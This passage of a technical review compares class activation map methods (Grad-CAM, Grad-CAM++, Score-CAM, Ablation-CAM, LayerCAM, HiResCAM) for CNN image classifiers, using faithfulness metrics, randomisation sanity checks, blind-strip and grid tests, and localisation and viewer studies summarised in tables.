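The shape of the mask still affects the results somewhat. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring the maps, or replacing each value with the largest one nearby, lowered the network's accuracy under ROAD in most comparisons, which counts as an improvement when the test removes the most important pixels. But blurring can't add information about the network, so part of the improvement must come from the mask's shape. This matters less when all the maps come from the same coarse layer, because enlarging them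 blurs them all equally. It could matter when LayerCAM adds finer layers and the other methods use only the last one.

### Which score tracks the truth?

Domeniconi and colleagues checked the scores against images for which they knew the correct explanation. They pasted circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trained networks to name the shape. The backgrounds were equally likely for all six classes, so they gave no clue to the class. The networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy, so the researchers took the shape's pixels as the true explanation.

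They then made maps with ten explanation methods, including Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LayerCAM, on four networks. They calculated how strongly each score correlated with the maps' similarity to the true explanation. Average drop had the weakest correlation. It also came last on FunnyBirds, another artificial dataset, which measures how much each part of a drawn bird matters by removing it.

The best metric on the shapes was ARCC, the researchers' own proposal, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of average drop. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD were about equal. Unlike ROAD, ARCC is affected by the map's brightness. When the researchers took the eighth root of a Grad-CAM++ map, ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63, while ROAD stayed at 0.71.

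The experiment somewhat favours small, tight maps. A network could tell a square from a triangle by the corners alone, and a map of the corners would then be faithful but would match the whole shape poorly. ARCC penalises large maps, which helps it when the true areas are small. All the class activation maps also came from the end of each network's first stage, where most of these methods work badly. Still, average drop came last on two quite different datasets.

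### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to use average drop. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, reported it for seven methods on ResNet-50, with soft masks and six datasets, four of them photographs of plant diseases. They also reported insertion minus deletion, which ignores the brightness of a map. The table gives average drop (lower is better) and insertion minus deletion (higher is better):

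| Dataset | Drop, Grad-CAM | Drop, Grad-CAM++ | Drop, Score-CAM | Ins. − del., Grad-CAM | Ins. − del., Grad-CAM++ | Ins. − del., Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 26.3 | 23.6 | 20.1 | 43.0 | 39.1 | 43.8 |
| Pascal VOC | 11.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 47.1 | 41.5 | 55.7 |
| Plant Village | 26.4 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 30.8 | 38.0 | 47.3 |
| Plant Leaves | 15.7 | 18.6 | 16.8 | 48.6 | 43.5 | 50.2 |
| Plant K | 15.7 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 71.1 | 69.3 | 74.9 |
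| Apple Disease | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 17.2 | 16.1 |

Grad-CAM++ beats Grad-CAM on average drop in five of the six datasets, but Grad-CAM wins in four of the six on insertion minus deletion, which depends only on the order of the pixels. The winner differs between the two scores on ImageNet, Pascal VOC and Plant K. Score-CAM beats Grad-CAM on insertion minus deletion in all six datasets, so its advantage on that score does not depend on bright maps.

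Fusion-CAM combines the maps from Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. Where the two maps agree, it takes roughly the larger value, which makes the result brighter. On ImageNet, its average drop was 13.25 per cent, much better than the 19.29 per cent for Group-CAM, a faster relative of Score-CAM (lower is better). Their insertion-minus-deletion scores were almost equal, at 47.86 for Fusion-CAM and 47.62 for Group-CAM.

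The next table lists average drops for the last convolutional layer, grouped by the network's input. All rows use ImageNet images, and only Desai and Ramaswamy's tests include Ablation-CAM.

| Network | What the network saw | Source | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Soft mask | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 46.6 | 36.8 | – | – |
| VGG-16 | Soft mask | Poppi and colleagues | 66.4 | 32.9 | 26.1 | – |
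| VGG-16 | Half the pixels muted | Wang and colleagues | 47.8 | 45.5 | 31.5 | – |
| VGG-16 | Top 50% of pixels | Desai and Ramaswamy | 40.3 | 53.3 | – | 34.5 |
| VGG-16 | Top 30% of pixels | Desai and Ramaswamy | 43.4 | 60.0 | – | 38.9 |
| AlexNet | Soft mask | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 82.9 | 62.8 | – | – |
| AlexNet | Top 20% of pixels | Desai and Ramaswamy | 80.7 | 78.2 | – | 76.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Soft mask | Poppi and colleagues | 33.0 | 12.8 | 8.6 | – |
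| ResNet-50 | Soft mask | Dekdegue and colleagues | 26.3 | 23.6 | 20.1 | – |

The masking rule may explain why Grad-CAM++ leads clearly with soft masks but only narrowly, or not at all, when every map keeps the same number of pixels. It can't explain why papers that used the same rule differ. Grad-CAM++ beats Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 by 20 points in one paper and by less than 3 in another. Cai found the two methods within half a point of each other at the layer just before pooling, so other layers or other versions of the formulas probably account for the larger gaps. In Dekdegue and colleagues' results, XGrad-CAM also differs from Grad-CAM by almost 4 points, although the two are identical at that layer.

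Some researchers now measure faithfulness with deletion and insertion instead of average drop. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left out average drop and increase in confidence, citing a published critique of both, but cautioned that deletion and insertion also give the network images unlike any it has seen. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, used the same two tests to check whether their system relied on the signer's hand. They added a randomisation test because a plausible map is not evidence of faithfulness.

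LayerCAM is missing from most of these comparisons. Domeniconi and colleagues included it in a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the end of each network's first stage. LayerCAM's ARCC score was higher than Grad-CAM++'s on all four networks and higher than Score-CAM's on three. On ResNet-18, for example, LayerCAM scored 0.52 and the other two scored 0.37. LayerCAM should have an advantage in early layers, so this result does not carry over to the last layer.

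Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared all five methods at a late layer and tested the differences for statistical significance. CASE is their own variant of Grad-CAM, which removes the part of the gradient that a class shares with the classes the network most often confuses with it. They took up to 1,000 correctly classified images per network, removed the top 5 per cent of pixels and measured how many percentage points of confidence the network lost. More is better, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from CASE:

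| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.19 | 11.31 | 13.60 | 13.28 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.72 | 12.44 | 13.95 | 10.20* |
| Ablation-CAM | 16.96* | 11.40 | 13.39 | 13.54 |
| Score-CAM | 20.59 | 12.48 | 13.49 | 14.73* |
| LayerCAM | 16.86* | 12.48 | 14.05 | 15.39* |
| CASE | 20.52 | 11.63 | 14.11 | 13.17 |

The test removes the same number of pixels for every method, so a map gets no advantage from being large or bright. On ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, no method differs significantly from CASE. On VGG-19, which has fully connected layers, LayerCAM does best and Grad-CAM++ clearly worst. Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ outperformed CASE on VGG-19, but CASE did better in their figures. Grad-CAM++'s low score agrees with Desai and Ramaswamy's finding on VGG-16.

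The significance tests compare each method only with CASE, so they do not show directly whether Grad-CAM++ is worse than Grad-CAM on VGG-19. The 3.08-point gap between the two is probably real, because it is slightly larger than the gap between Grad-CAM++ and CASE, which had a p-value below 0.0001. The table also contains twenty comparisons, so one would be expected to look significant by chance. A standard correction for this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, which would leave only two of the five asterisks, those for Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM on VGG-19.

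## Do the maps depend on what the network learned and could see?

However well it scores on masking tests, a faithful map must change when the network loses what it learned in training, and it must stay dark wherever the network can't receive information from the image. In published tests, Grad-CAM++ had trouble with both requirements, and LayerCAM had trouble with the first.

### Replacing the parameters with random numbers

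Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made a map with a trained network, replaced some of the learned parameters with random numbers, made the map again and compared the two. In the cascading version, they randomised the network block by block, starting with the layer that produces the class scores, until no learned parameters were left. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

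The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the positions in an image identically and about 0 if the maps are unrelated.

Guided backpropagation, the pixel-level technique that Selvaraju and colleagues combined with Grad-CAM, failed the test. Its images stayed the same even when every parameter was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Grad-CAM's maps did change, so Adebayo and colleagues counted it as passing. On Inception-v3, however, a second measure, which compares the two maps patch by patch, stayed about as high for Grad-CAM as for guided backpropagation, so the verdict depends partly on the measure used.

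Adebayo and colleagues also warned against judging the test by eye. With integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank, the shape of a bird was still recognisable after they randomised several blocks, but the signs of the values had changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map was zero.

Wang and colleagues repeated this warning in the Score-CAM paper but judged their own test by eye. They randomised VGG-16 from the top down and printed example maps from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. The maps visibly changed, so they concluded that all three methods pass. The pictures rule out a complete failure like that of guided backpropagation, at least on those images. But without a measure of how similar the maps are before and after randomisation, the pictures can't show whether one method depends on the parameters more than another.

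### Correlations on brain scans

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did measure the similarity, and their results are less reassuring. They used an EfficientNet-B1 network that sorts brain scans into three types of tumour and "no tumour" with 97.9 per cent accuracy. They compared maps for 60 scans, repeated the test with five sets of random parameters and averaged the absolute values of the rank correlations. All the maps in this table come from the deepest convolutional layer, which has an 8 by 8 grid (lower is better):

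| Randomised part of the network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | LayerCAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.330 | 0.683 | 0.920 | 0.265 |
| Everything from the classifier down to block 6 | 0.278 | 0.355 | 0.553 | 0.276 |
| Everything from the classifier down to block 3 | 0.302 | 0.364 | 0.575 | 0.304 |

With a random classifier, the network can no longer distinguish one tumour from another, yet LayerCAM's map hardly changed and Grad-CAM++ kept much of its map. In the first row, the differences between methods are far larger than the variation between sets of random parameters, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.028. In the other two rows, that variation was greater, and only LayerCAM clearly differs from the other methods.

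Because the researchers took the absolute values of the correlations, even unrelated maps average more than zero, so Grad-CAM's 0.33 does not mean that a third of its map survived. Unrelated maps would average about 0.10 if they had 64 independent positions, and more if they were smooth, with similar values at neighbouring positions. *FedXCrop* (2026), which describes a system for detecting crop diseases, reports similar figures for Grad-CAM on 40 photographs of apple leaves. The correlation was 0.39 with a random classifier and 0.18 when the whole network was random.

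### How clipping preserves a map

Randomising only the classifier leaves every channel of the last convolutional layer unchanged. Only the weights change, so the first row of the table shows how much each method's map depends on its weights.

LayerCAM differs from HiResCAM only in clipping negative gradients, so clipping must account for the difference between 0.27 and 0.92.

For example, if every channel is three times as active at a position inside the brain as at one near its edge, any set of positive weights, trained or random, makes the first position three times as bright. If weights can also be negative, the channels may cancel out or add up to a negative number, and the final ReLU then leaves the position black. Clipping negative weights to zero prevents this, so strongly active positions always stay bright.

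Real channels don't all have the same pattern, but clipping preserves part of the map even if their patterns are unrelated. If many equally strong channels have unrelated patterns and each gets a random weight from a normal distribution centred on zero, two maps made with different random weights have an average correlation of zero. Clipping the negative weights before making the maps raises that average to 1/π, or about 0.32. Any pattern the channels share, such as a bright brain on a black background, raises it further.

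Similarly, when Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random gradients, the structure of the image dominated the result. With integrated gradients, the correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the values but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept them. Randomisation mostly scrambles the signs, and clipping discards much of the sign information.

LayerCAM's map probably changed less than Grad-CAM++'s because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues read the channels before the network's activation function, where values can be negative. Grad-CAM++ adds these negative values to the map, so channels can still partly cancel each other out. LayerCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient, which is usually close to zero where the value is strongly negative, so mostly positive values remain. Clipping alone does not explain the difference, because the two methods produce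 nearly the same map when applied just before global average pooling. The study did not test the explanation based on layer choice.

It also left Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM out of the randomisation test. Score-CAM's softmax across channels makes all its weights positive, so its map could survive the test in the same way, especially in software that makes the weights nearly equal. Ablation-CAM allows negative weights and should behave more like Grad-CAM.

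For the brain-scan network, a LayerCAM map that highlights a tumour is weak evidence that the classifier learned to recognise tumours, because a random classifier produces almost the same map. The result may not hold for other networks or layers. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that they used LayerCAM only at the deepest layer, although Jiang and colleagues designed it for earlier layers.

### When a map is right not to change

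The randomisation test assumes that the correct map for a random network looks very different from the correct map for a trained one. Binder, Weber and colleagues disputed this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers barely respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use the lake, and a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomisation. Strongly active channels are also likely to have a large effect on the output whatever the weights above them.

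Randomising a layer changes the output of some networks only a little. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, because the network has connections that carry the signal around each block. In such cases, a faithful map should also change little.

They also object that a method that drew a new random pattern each time would get a nearly perfect score on the randomisation test, although its maps would explain nothing. Methods with noisy gradients get some of the same advantage. In their experiments, guided backpropagation failed the test but did better than plain gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. They concluded that the test should not be used to rank methods.

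The result also depends on the task. Most photographs in the standard datasets show one object, so a map of that object looks reasonable for nearly any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Even guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network.

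Image structure is a legitimate reason for some of LayerCAM's correlation on the brain scans, but probably not all of it. LayerCAM's map is supposed to show support for one class, so it should change when a random classifier makes many of the channels that supported that class count against it. A map of where the network responds at all could reasonably stay similar. HiResCAM's map, which keeps those negative contributions, changed a great deal. Some of that change may be noise, so the table does not prove that HiResCAM is the most faithful of the four methods.

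A good randomisation score is even harder to interpret. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM's randomisation scores on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt network were all zero or very small, which would normally count as excellent. It attributes them to a known problem with noise in gradient-based methods and concludes that these scores are unsuitable for Grad-CAM. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

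### Four photographs in a grid

Tests with a known answer avoid some of these difficulties. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and made a map for the class of one of them. They scored each map by the share of its positive values that fell in that photograph's cell, so a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. They tested all five class activation methods on VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence.

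In the plain version of the test, the network receives the whole grid, so a low score does not prove that the map is wrong. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the fur in one may raise the network's score for the other breed.

Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each cell its own classifier, so the score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three. They put another photograph of the same class in the bottom-right cell, where any brightness in the map is certainly an error.

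The results for VGG-11 were as follows:

| Method | Whole grid, map at the input | Whole grid, last convolutional layer | Separate cells, last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Edges bright in all four cells | Much better | Both cells of the class bright |
| Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | Edges bright in all four cells | Better, but poor for about half the images | Both cells of the class bright |
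| LayerCAM | Weak and noisy | Better, but poor for about half the images | Only the connected cell bright |

At the input, every method except LayerCAM had a lower median score than an even map. Only the last column shows definite errors, which come from giving each channel a single weight.

Suppose a channel responds to dogs' faces and has an activation of 5 at two positions, one in the top-left cell and one in the bottom-right. The gradient of the top-left score is 0.4 throughout the top-left cell and zero in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.1 and multiplies the whole channel by that average, so both faces get a brightness of 0.5. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, which gives 2 for the top-left face and 0 for the bottom-right one.

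Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM have the same problem, although they don't use gradients. Removing the channel lowers the score only because of the top-left dog, but Ablation-CAM applies the resulting weight to both dogs. Score-CAM's mask leaves both dogs visible, and the resulting weight applies to both even though the score came from only one. Measuring a channel's importance more accurately can't solve this problem, because no single weight is right for both cells.

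LayerCAM's perfect result follows from its formula. The gradient is zero in a disconnected cell, so the map is zero there too. LayerCAM got the same result at the input layer, where its maps for the whole grid were weak and noisy. The test with separate cells therefore detects one kind of error and does not show that LayerCAM's maps are good in general. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the test also can't show whether a map highlights the right features within the connected cell.

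### A network with a blind strip

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained one ordinary classifier so that it could not use the bottom of the image. They started from VGG-16, removed the last pooling step and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of the 14 by 14 feature grid to the next layer.

Pixels near the middle of the image still influence the rows above through overlapping filters, but the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the image, have no effect on any class score. The network was still a realistic classifier. Its first guess was right for 66.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without this blind strip.

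Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip. They joined pieces of real photographs for one set and made the other with the image generator DALL·E 3. To score a map, they took the square root of the sum of its squared values, first for the blind strip and then for the whole image. The table gives the first result as a percentage of the second. A faithful map scores 0, and an evenly bright one would score 49.

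| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM all highlight the animal that the network cannot see. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, and the standard deviation between pictures was about 10 points, so the order of these three means little. Grad-CAM++ did worst of the four on both sets, as expected from its clipping.

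The study did not include LayerCAM, whose map would also be zero in the bottom nine rows of the grid because the gradients there are zero.

However, HiResCAM's maps were also dark over pixels that affected the score. They were dark over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, although only 24 per cent of the image could not affect the score. The pixels in between affected it through the rows above them, and HiResCAM showed their effect in those rows. LayerCAM would do the same at this layer. A dark area in one of these maps therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored that part of the image.

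Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM has this problem before any training. They analysed a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer, with random parameters and the lower half disconnected. The expected brightness at position (i, j) is at least

$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert$$

Here V is the number of channels, which must be above 20, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the random parameters. The grid has hw positions before pooling and h′w′ after it, and $\lVert m\rVert$ is the norm of the pixel values in the patch that the position responds to. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the disconnected half.

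With random weights of both signs, the weighted sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive. The final ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average is above zero. The proof covers only an untrained network, and the evidence for trained networks comes from the experiment.

Grad-CAM and LayerCAM have opposite weaknesses. Grad-CAM's map changed with a random classifier but highlighted regions that the network could not use. LayerCAM's map did not highlight those regions, but it hardly changed with a random classifier on the brain scans. Grad-CAM++, which combines clipping with a single weight per channel, had trouble on both tests, while HiResCAM, which uses neither, did well on both.

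### Several speakers in one recording

In *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) tested Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LayerCAM on a network that had learned to recognise 5,994 speakers by their voices. The network's input is a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other.

On recordings of one person, the three methods did about equally well when the researchers removed or restored parts of the sound in the map's order. Differences appeared when they joined recordings of several people. In one arrangement, the person to find, A, spoke between two passages by another speaker, B. The researchers made a map for A, used it as a soft mask on the spectrogram and checked whether the network now named A. Without a mask it did so for 15.35 per cent of the recordings. The table gives the percentage with each map:

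| Part of the network | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 15.15 | 12.10 | 4.15 |
| Second block | 15.70 | 16.00 | 35.20 |
| Fourth (last) block | 17.20 | 16.15 | 24.05 |
| All four blocks averaged | 16.10 | 16.10 | 44.60 |

LayerCAM's maps largely isolated A's voice, while those of Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM let both voices through. This is probably because Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM give each channel a single weight, and a channel that responds to some quality of A's voice may also respond to B's.

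Li and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that LayerCAM is the only reliable method of the three. They write that LayerCAM improved accuracy at every layer, but its map from the first block reduced accuracy to 4.15 per cent. The network's input also includes both speakers, so B's speech, unlike a disconnected cell, could have affected the score for A, and a map that highlights some of it is not necessarily wrong. Because the method must be given the speaker to look for, the higher accuracy measures how well the map separates the voices, not how well the system would identify an unknown speaker.

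The experiment limits what we can conclude from the brain scans. A map that hardly depended on the classifier would highlight all the speech, whoever was talking. LayerCAM's maps singled out A's speech, so in this network they must have depended on what the classifier had learned about A's voice.

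## Finding objects and pleasing viewers

A network may learn to recognise boats by the water around them, because nearly every boat in its training photographs is afloat. A faithful map for "boat" would then be bright over the water and dark over the hull. This map would score poorly on a test that compares maps with boxes drawn around the boats, while a map of the boat alone would score well even though the network had ignored the boat.

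Eshghi and colleagues mention ducks and water as a similar pair. Someone checking the network needs the map to show the water, because that reveals the shortcut, while someone cutting boats out of photographs needs it to show the whole boat, regardless of what the network relied on. Jiang and colleagues designed LayerCAM for the second purpose and tested it on locating objects, outlining them and finding defects.

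A map can also do well on faithfulness and poorly on localisation when the network does use the object. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) compared a new kind of map with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on photographs of birds. The new maps did best on insertion and deletion but overlapped least with the birds' outlines, at 0.32 against 0.58 for Score-CAM. Shu's explanation is that a few distinctive parts can matter for the decision without covering the whole object.

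A map can also locate an object when the classifier is poor. Wang and colleagues observed that Score-CAM could locate objects with a VGG-16 network that classified only 22.0 per cent of images correctly, though the map was noisier than one made after further training had raised accuracy to 90.1 per cent. The channels can apparently respond to an object even when the network misclassifies it.

### Box overlap and brightness

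Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested localisation on Pascal VOC 2012 with a VGG-16 network fine-tuned on that dataset. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and kept the pixels above a threshold. The score is the area that these pixels share with the object's boxes, divided by the total area that the two cover together:

| Threshold | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
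| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

With no threshold, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ perform almost equally well. Grad-CAM++ leads only when a threshold removes the fainter parts of the map, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues took as support for their view that Grad-CAM shows objects too faintly.

They used the same threshold for both methods to make the comparison fair, but a shared threshold favours the brighter map, as soft masks do. With each method at its best of the three thresholds, Grad-CAM++ scores 0.38 and Grad-CAM 0.33. That gap is half the gap at a threshold of 0.25, and Grad-CAM might do better still at a threshold between 0 and 0.25.

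An older result also casts doubt on the idea that uneven footprints make Grad-CAM's boxes inaccurate. Selvaraju and colleagues tried weighting each channel by its largest gradient instead of its average gradient. In the footprint example, this would give all three channels a weight of 1, which is the correction Grad-CAM++ was supposed to make. On ImageNet, 59.96 per cent of boxes were wrong with the largest gradient and 59.65 per cent with the average. Evening out the footprints therefore did not improve the boxes, although the largest gradient is more sensitive to noise, which may have cancelled some benefit.

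### How the measure changes the order

Wang and colleagues avoided thresholds by adding up the map's values inside the box and dividing by the sum of all its values. On 500 ImageNet photographs, 63.7 per cent of Score-CAM's total fell inside the box, compared with 49.3 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 48.1 per cent for Grad-CAM. They left out photographs in which the object filled more than half the image, because almost any map would do well on those.

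A map that was equally bright everywhere would score the percentage of the image that the box covers, which is at most 50 per cent for each of these photographs. The paper doesn't give the average box size, so we can't tell how far above that baseline the two gradient methods scored. Score-CAM's lead of more than 14 points is large whatever the baseline.

This measure favours concentrated maps, while overlap can favour broad ones. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used both on 1,401 photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, with an EfficientNet-B0 network and every map taken from the deepest convolutional layer. The table gives percentages, and higher is better in every column:

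| Method | Brightness inside the boxes (median) | Images with the brightest point inside | Overlap, threshold at half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2 | 89.0 | 37.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 64.5 | 88.2 | 42.8 |
| LayerCAM | 60.9 | 84.8 | 39.8 |
| HiResCAM | 73.0 | 91.4 | 34.8 |

Grad-CAM++ comes first on overlap and third on the share of brightness. HiResCAM comes first on the other two measures and last on overlap.

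Marking the entire image every time would give a better average overlap than any of the four methods, which makes the overlap scores look even less meaningful. The objects cover 44.4 per cent of the image on average, so the average overlap would also be 44.4 per cent. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the good overlap of diffuse maps to the large boxes. Their own, more concentrated maps had the best overlap for objects that covered less than a tenth of the image.

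Score-CAM was not part of that comparison, but Shu tested it with a ConvNeXt-Base network on photographs of birds and of pets:

| Method | Overlap, birds | Brightest point inside, birds | Overlap, pets | Brightest point inside, pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.401 | 0.614 | 0.294 | 0.379 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.345 | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.347 |
| Score-CAM | 0.576 | 0.544 | 0.470 | 0.409 |

Score-CAM has by far the highest overlap on both datasets, which agrees with its result on ImageNet. On the birds, however, its brightest point misses the object more often than that of either gradient method. Grad-CAM++ has a lower overlap than Grad-CAM here but a higher one on Pascal VOC, so neither of the two is the better localiser in general.

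### LayerCAM and the choice of threshold

LayerCAM's published results on ImageNet were better than those of its predecessors. Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) quote LayerCAM's results in *Region-CAM* alongside those for their own method. A photograph counts as a success if the network's top prediction is right and the box around the map's largest bright region has an overlap of at least one half with the marked box.

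Cai and Abhayaratne also turned the maps into outlines of objects in Pascal VOC's training images, using a ResNet-38 classifier, and measured the average overlap with the marked objects. For both tasks they repeated the measurement at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and took the average. All figures are percentages:

| Method | ImageNet boxes, chosen threshold | ImageNet boxes, average over thresholds | VOC outlines, best threshold | VOC outlines, average over thresholds |
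|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.6 | 26.6 | 44.8 | 25.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.4 | 28.9 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| LayerCAM | 47.2 | 27.3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| Region-CAM | 51.7 | 35.5 | 60.1 | 38.4 |

At the best threshold, LayerCAM's outlines score more than nine points higher than Grad-CAM's. On MS COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes, LayerCAM scored 31.4 and Grad-CAM 26.2. LayerCAM's finer layers therefore help people who want outlines, as Jiang and colleagues intended.

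When scores are averaged over all thresholds, the lead almost disappears and Grad-CAM++ overtakes LayerCAM on both tasks. Cai and Abhayaratne explain that merging layers leaves a few very bright points and a large area of weak values, so a high threshold removes most of the object. The average is a harsh test because nobody would choose most of those thresholds. But finding the best threshold requires images with marked objects, and people use these methods to outline objects because they have few or no such images.

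Settings other than the weights also affect the results. The original class activation map and Grad-CAM should agree in a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, but on MS COCO the original scored 20.2 and Grad-CAM scored 26.2. A difference in the layer used or in how the maps were scaled probably explains the gap, which is larger than LayerCAM's lead over Grad-CAM on that dataset.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar problem with five later localisation methods, which change how the network is trained. Their inventors generally reported better results than plain class activation mapping. But when other researchers compared all six methods under the same conditions on three datasets, plain class activation mapping had the highest average score, 61.2, and the best newer method scored 60.9. That study did not include Grad-CAM's four successors, but their published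 leads over Grad-CAM might also disappear in such a comparison.

Region-CAM shows that a map can locate objects better without any new information about the decision. It adds up positive gradients from several layers, sorts the positions into ten clusters with similar features, and gives every position its cluster's average value. This averaging raised the share of the ImageNet objects that Region-CAM located from 43.1 per cent, slightly below Grad-CAM, to 51.7 per cent. If a dog's ears and belly fall into the same cluster, brightness from the ears spreads to the belly, whether or not the belly affected the class score.

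### Do the newer maps find every dog?

The best-known claim for Grad-CAM++ is that it highlights every object of a class when a photograph contains several. Chattopadhyay and colleagues supported it with two photographs of dogs that they selected, in which Grad-CAM++ showed the animals more completely than Grad-CAM did. Wang and colleagues also used selected pictures to argue that Score-CAM finds all the objects and focuses on them more tightly. Neither paper reports how many objects each method finds over a set of photographs.

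Other hand-picked pictures support the opposite conclusion. *Multi-scale discriminative Region Discovery for Weakly-Supervised Object Localization* (2019) includes photographs of animals, boats and bicycles in which Grad-CAM++ finds only some of the objects and the paper's own method finds them all. These examples show that Grad-CAM++ can miss repeated objects, but not how often it does or whether Grad-CAM misses more.

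The localisation scores do not fill this gap:

- The Pascal VOC test in the Grad-CAM++ paper combines all the boxes of a class into one area. If one large dog takes up 80 per cent of that area and two small dogs take up 10 per cent each, a map of the large dog alone scores 0.80. A map that covers both small dogs and half of the large one scores only 0.60, although it touches all three.
- Wang and colleagues kept only photographs with a single box for the class.
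- The ImageNet test keeps only the largest connected bright region, so a second dog standing apart from the first is lost even if the map shows it clearly.

A proper count would use photographs in which people have marked each object separately, and record the share of objects each map highlights. Every map would have to highlight the same number of pixels, so that brighter maps had no advantage.

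Even then, a heatmap that missed a dog would only have failed at localisation. Researchers would have to show that the network used that dog before calling the heatmap unfaithful. They would need to test each dog alone as well as cover one at a time, because the network can rely on one dog when another is covered. Despite the missing counts, Eshghi and colleagues' 2026 review credits Grad-CAM++ with better explanations of multiple instances.

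### What viewers were asked

Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning to compare Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for 250 ImageNet photographs. The viewers knew the class but not which method had made each map. For every photograph they chose the map that they felt best described the object, or answered "same". Each photograph was worth one point, divided according to the votes. Desai and Ramaswamy reported a similar comparison for Ablation-CAM with ten viewers:

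| Study | New method | Grad-CAM | "Same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++, 13 viewers | 109.7 | 56.1 | 84.2 |
| Ablation-CAM, 10 viewers | 130.8 | 62.8 | 56.4 |

Viewers who had a preference chose Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM over Grad-CAM by about two to one in each case. The Grad-CAM++ study collected 3,250 answers from only 13 people, so even that many answers are weak evidence of how other viewers would choose. The two studies used different viewers and do not show whether people would prefer Ablation-CAM to Grad-CAM++.

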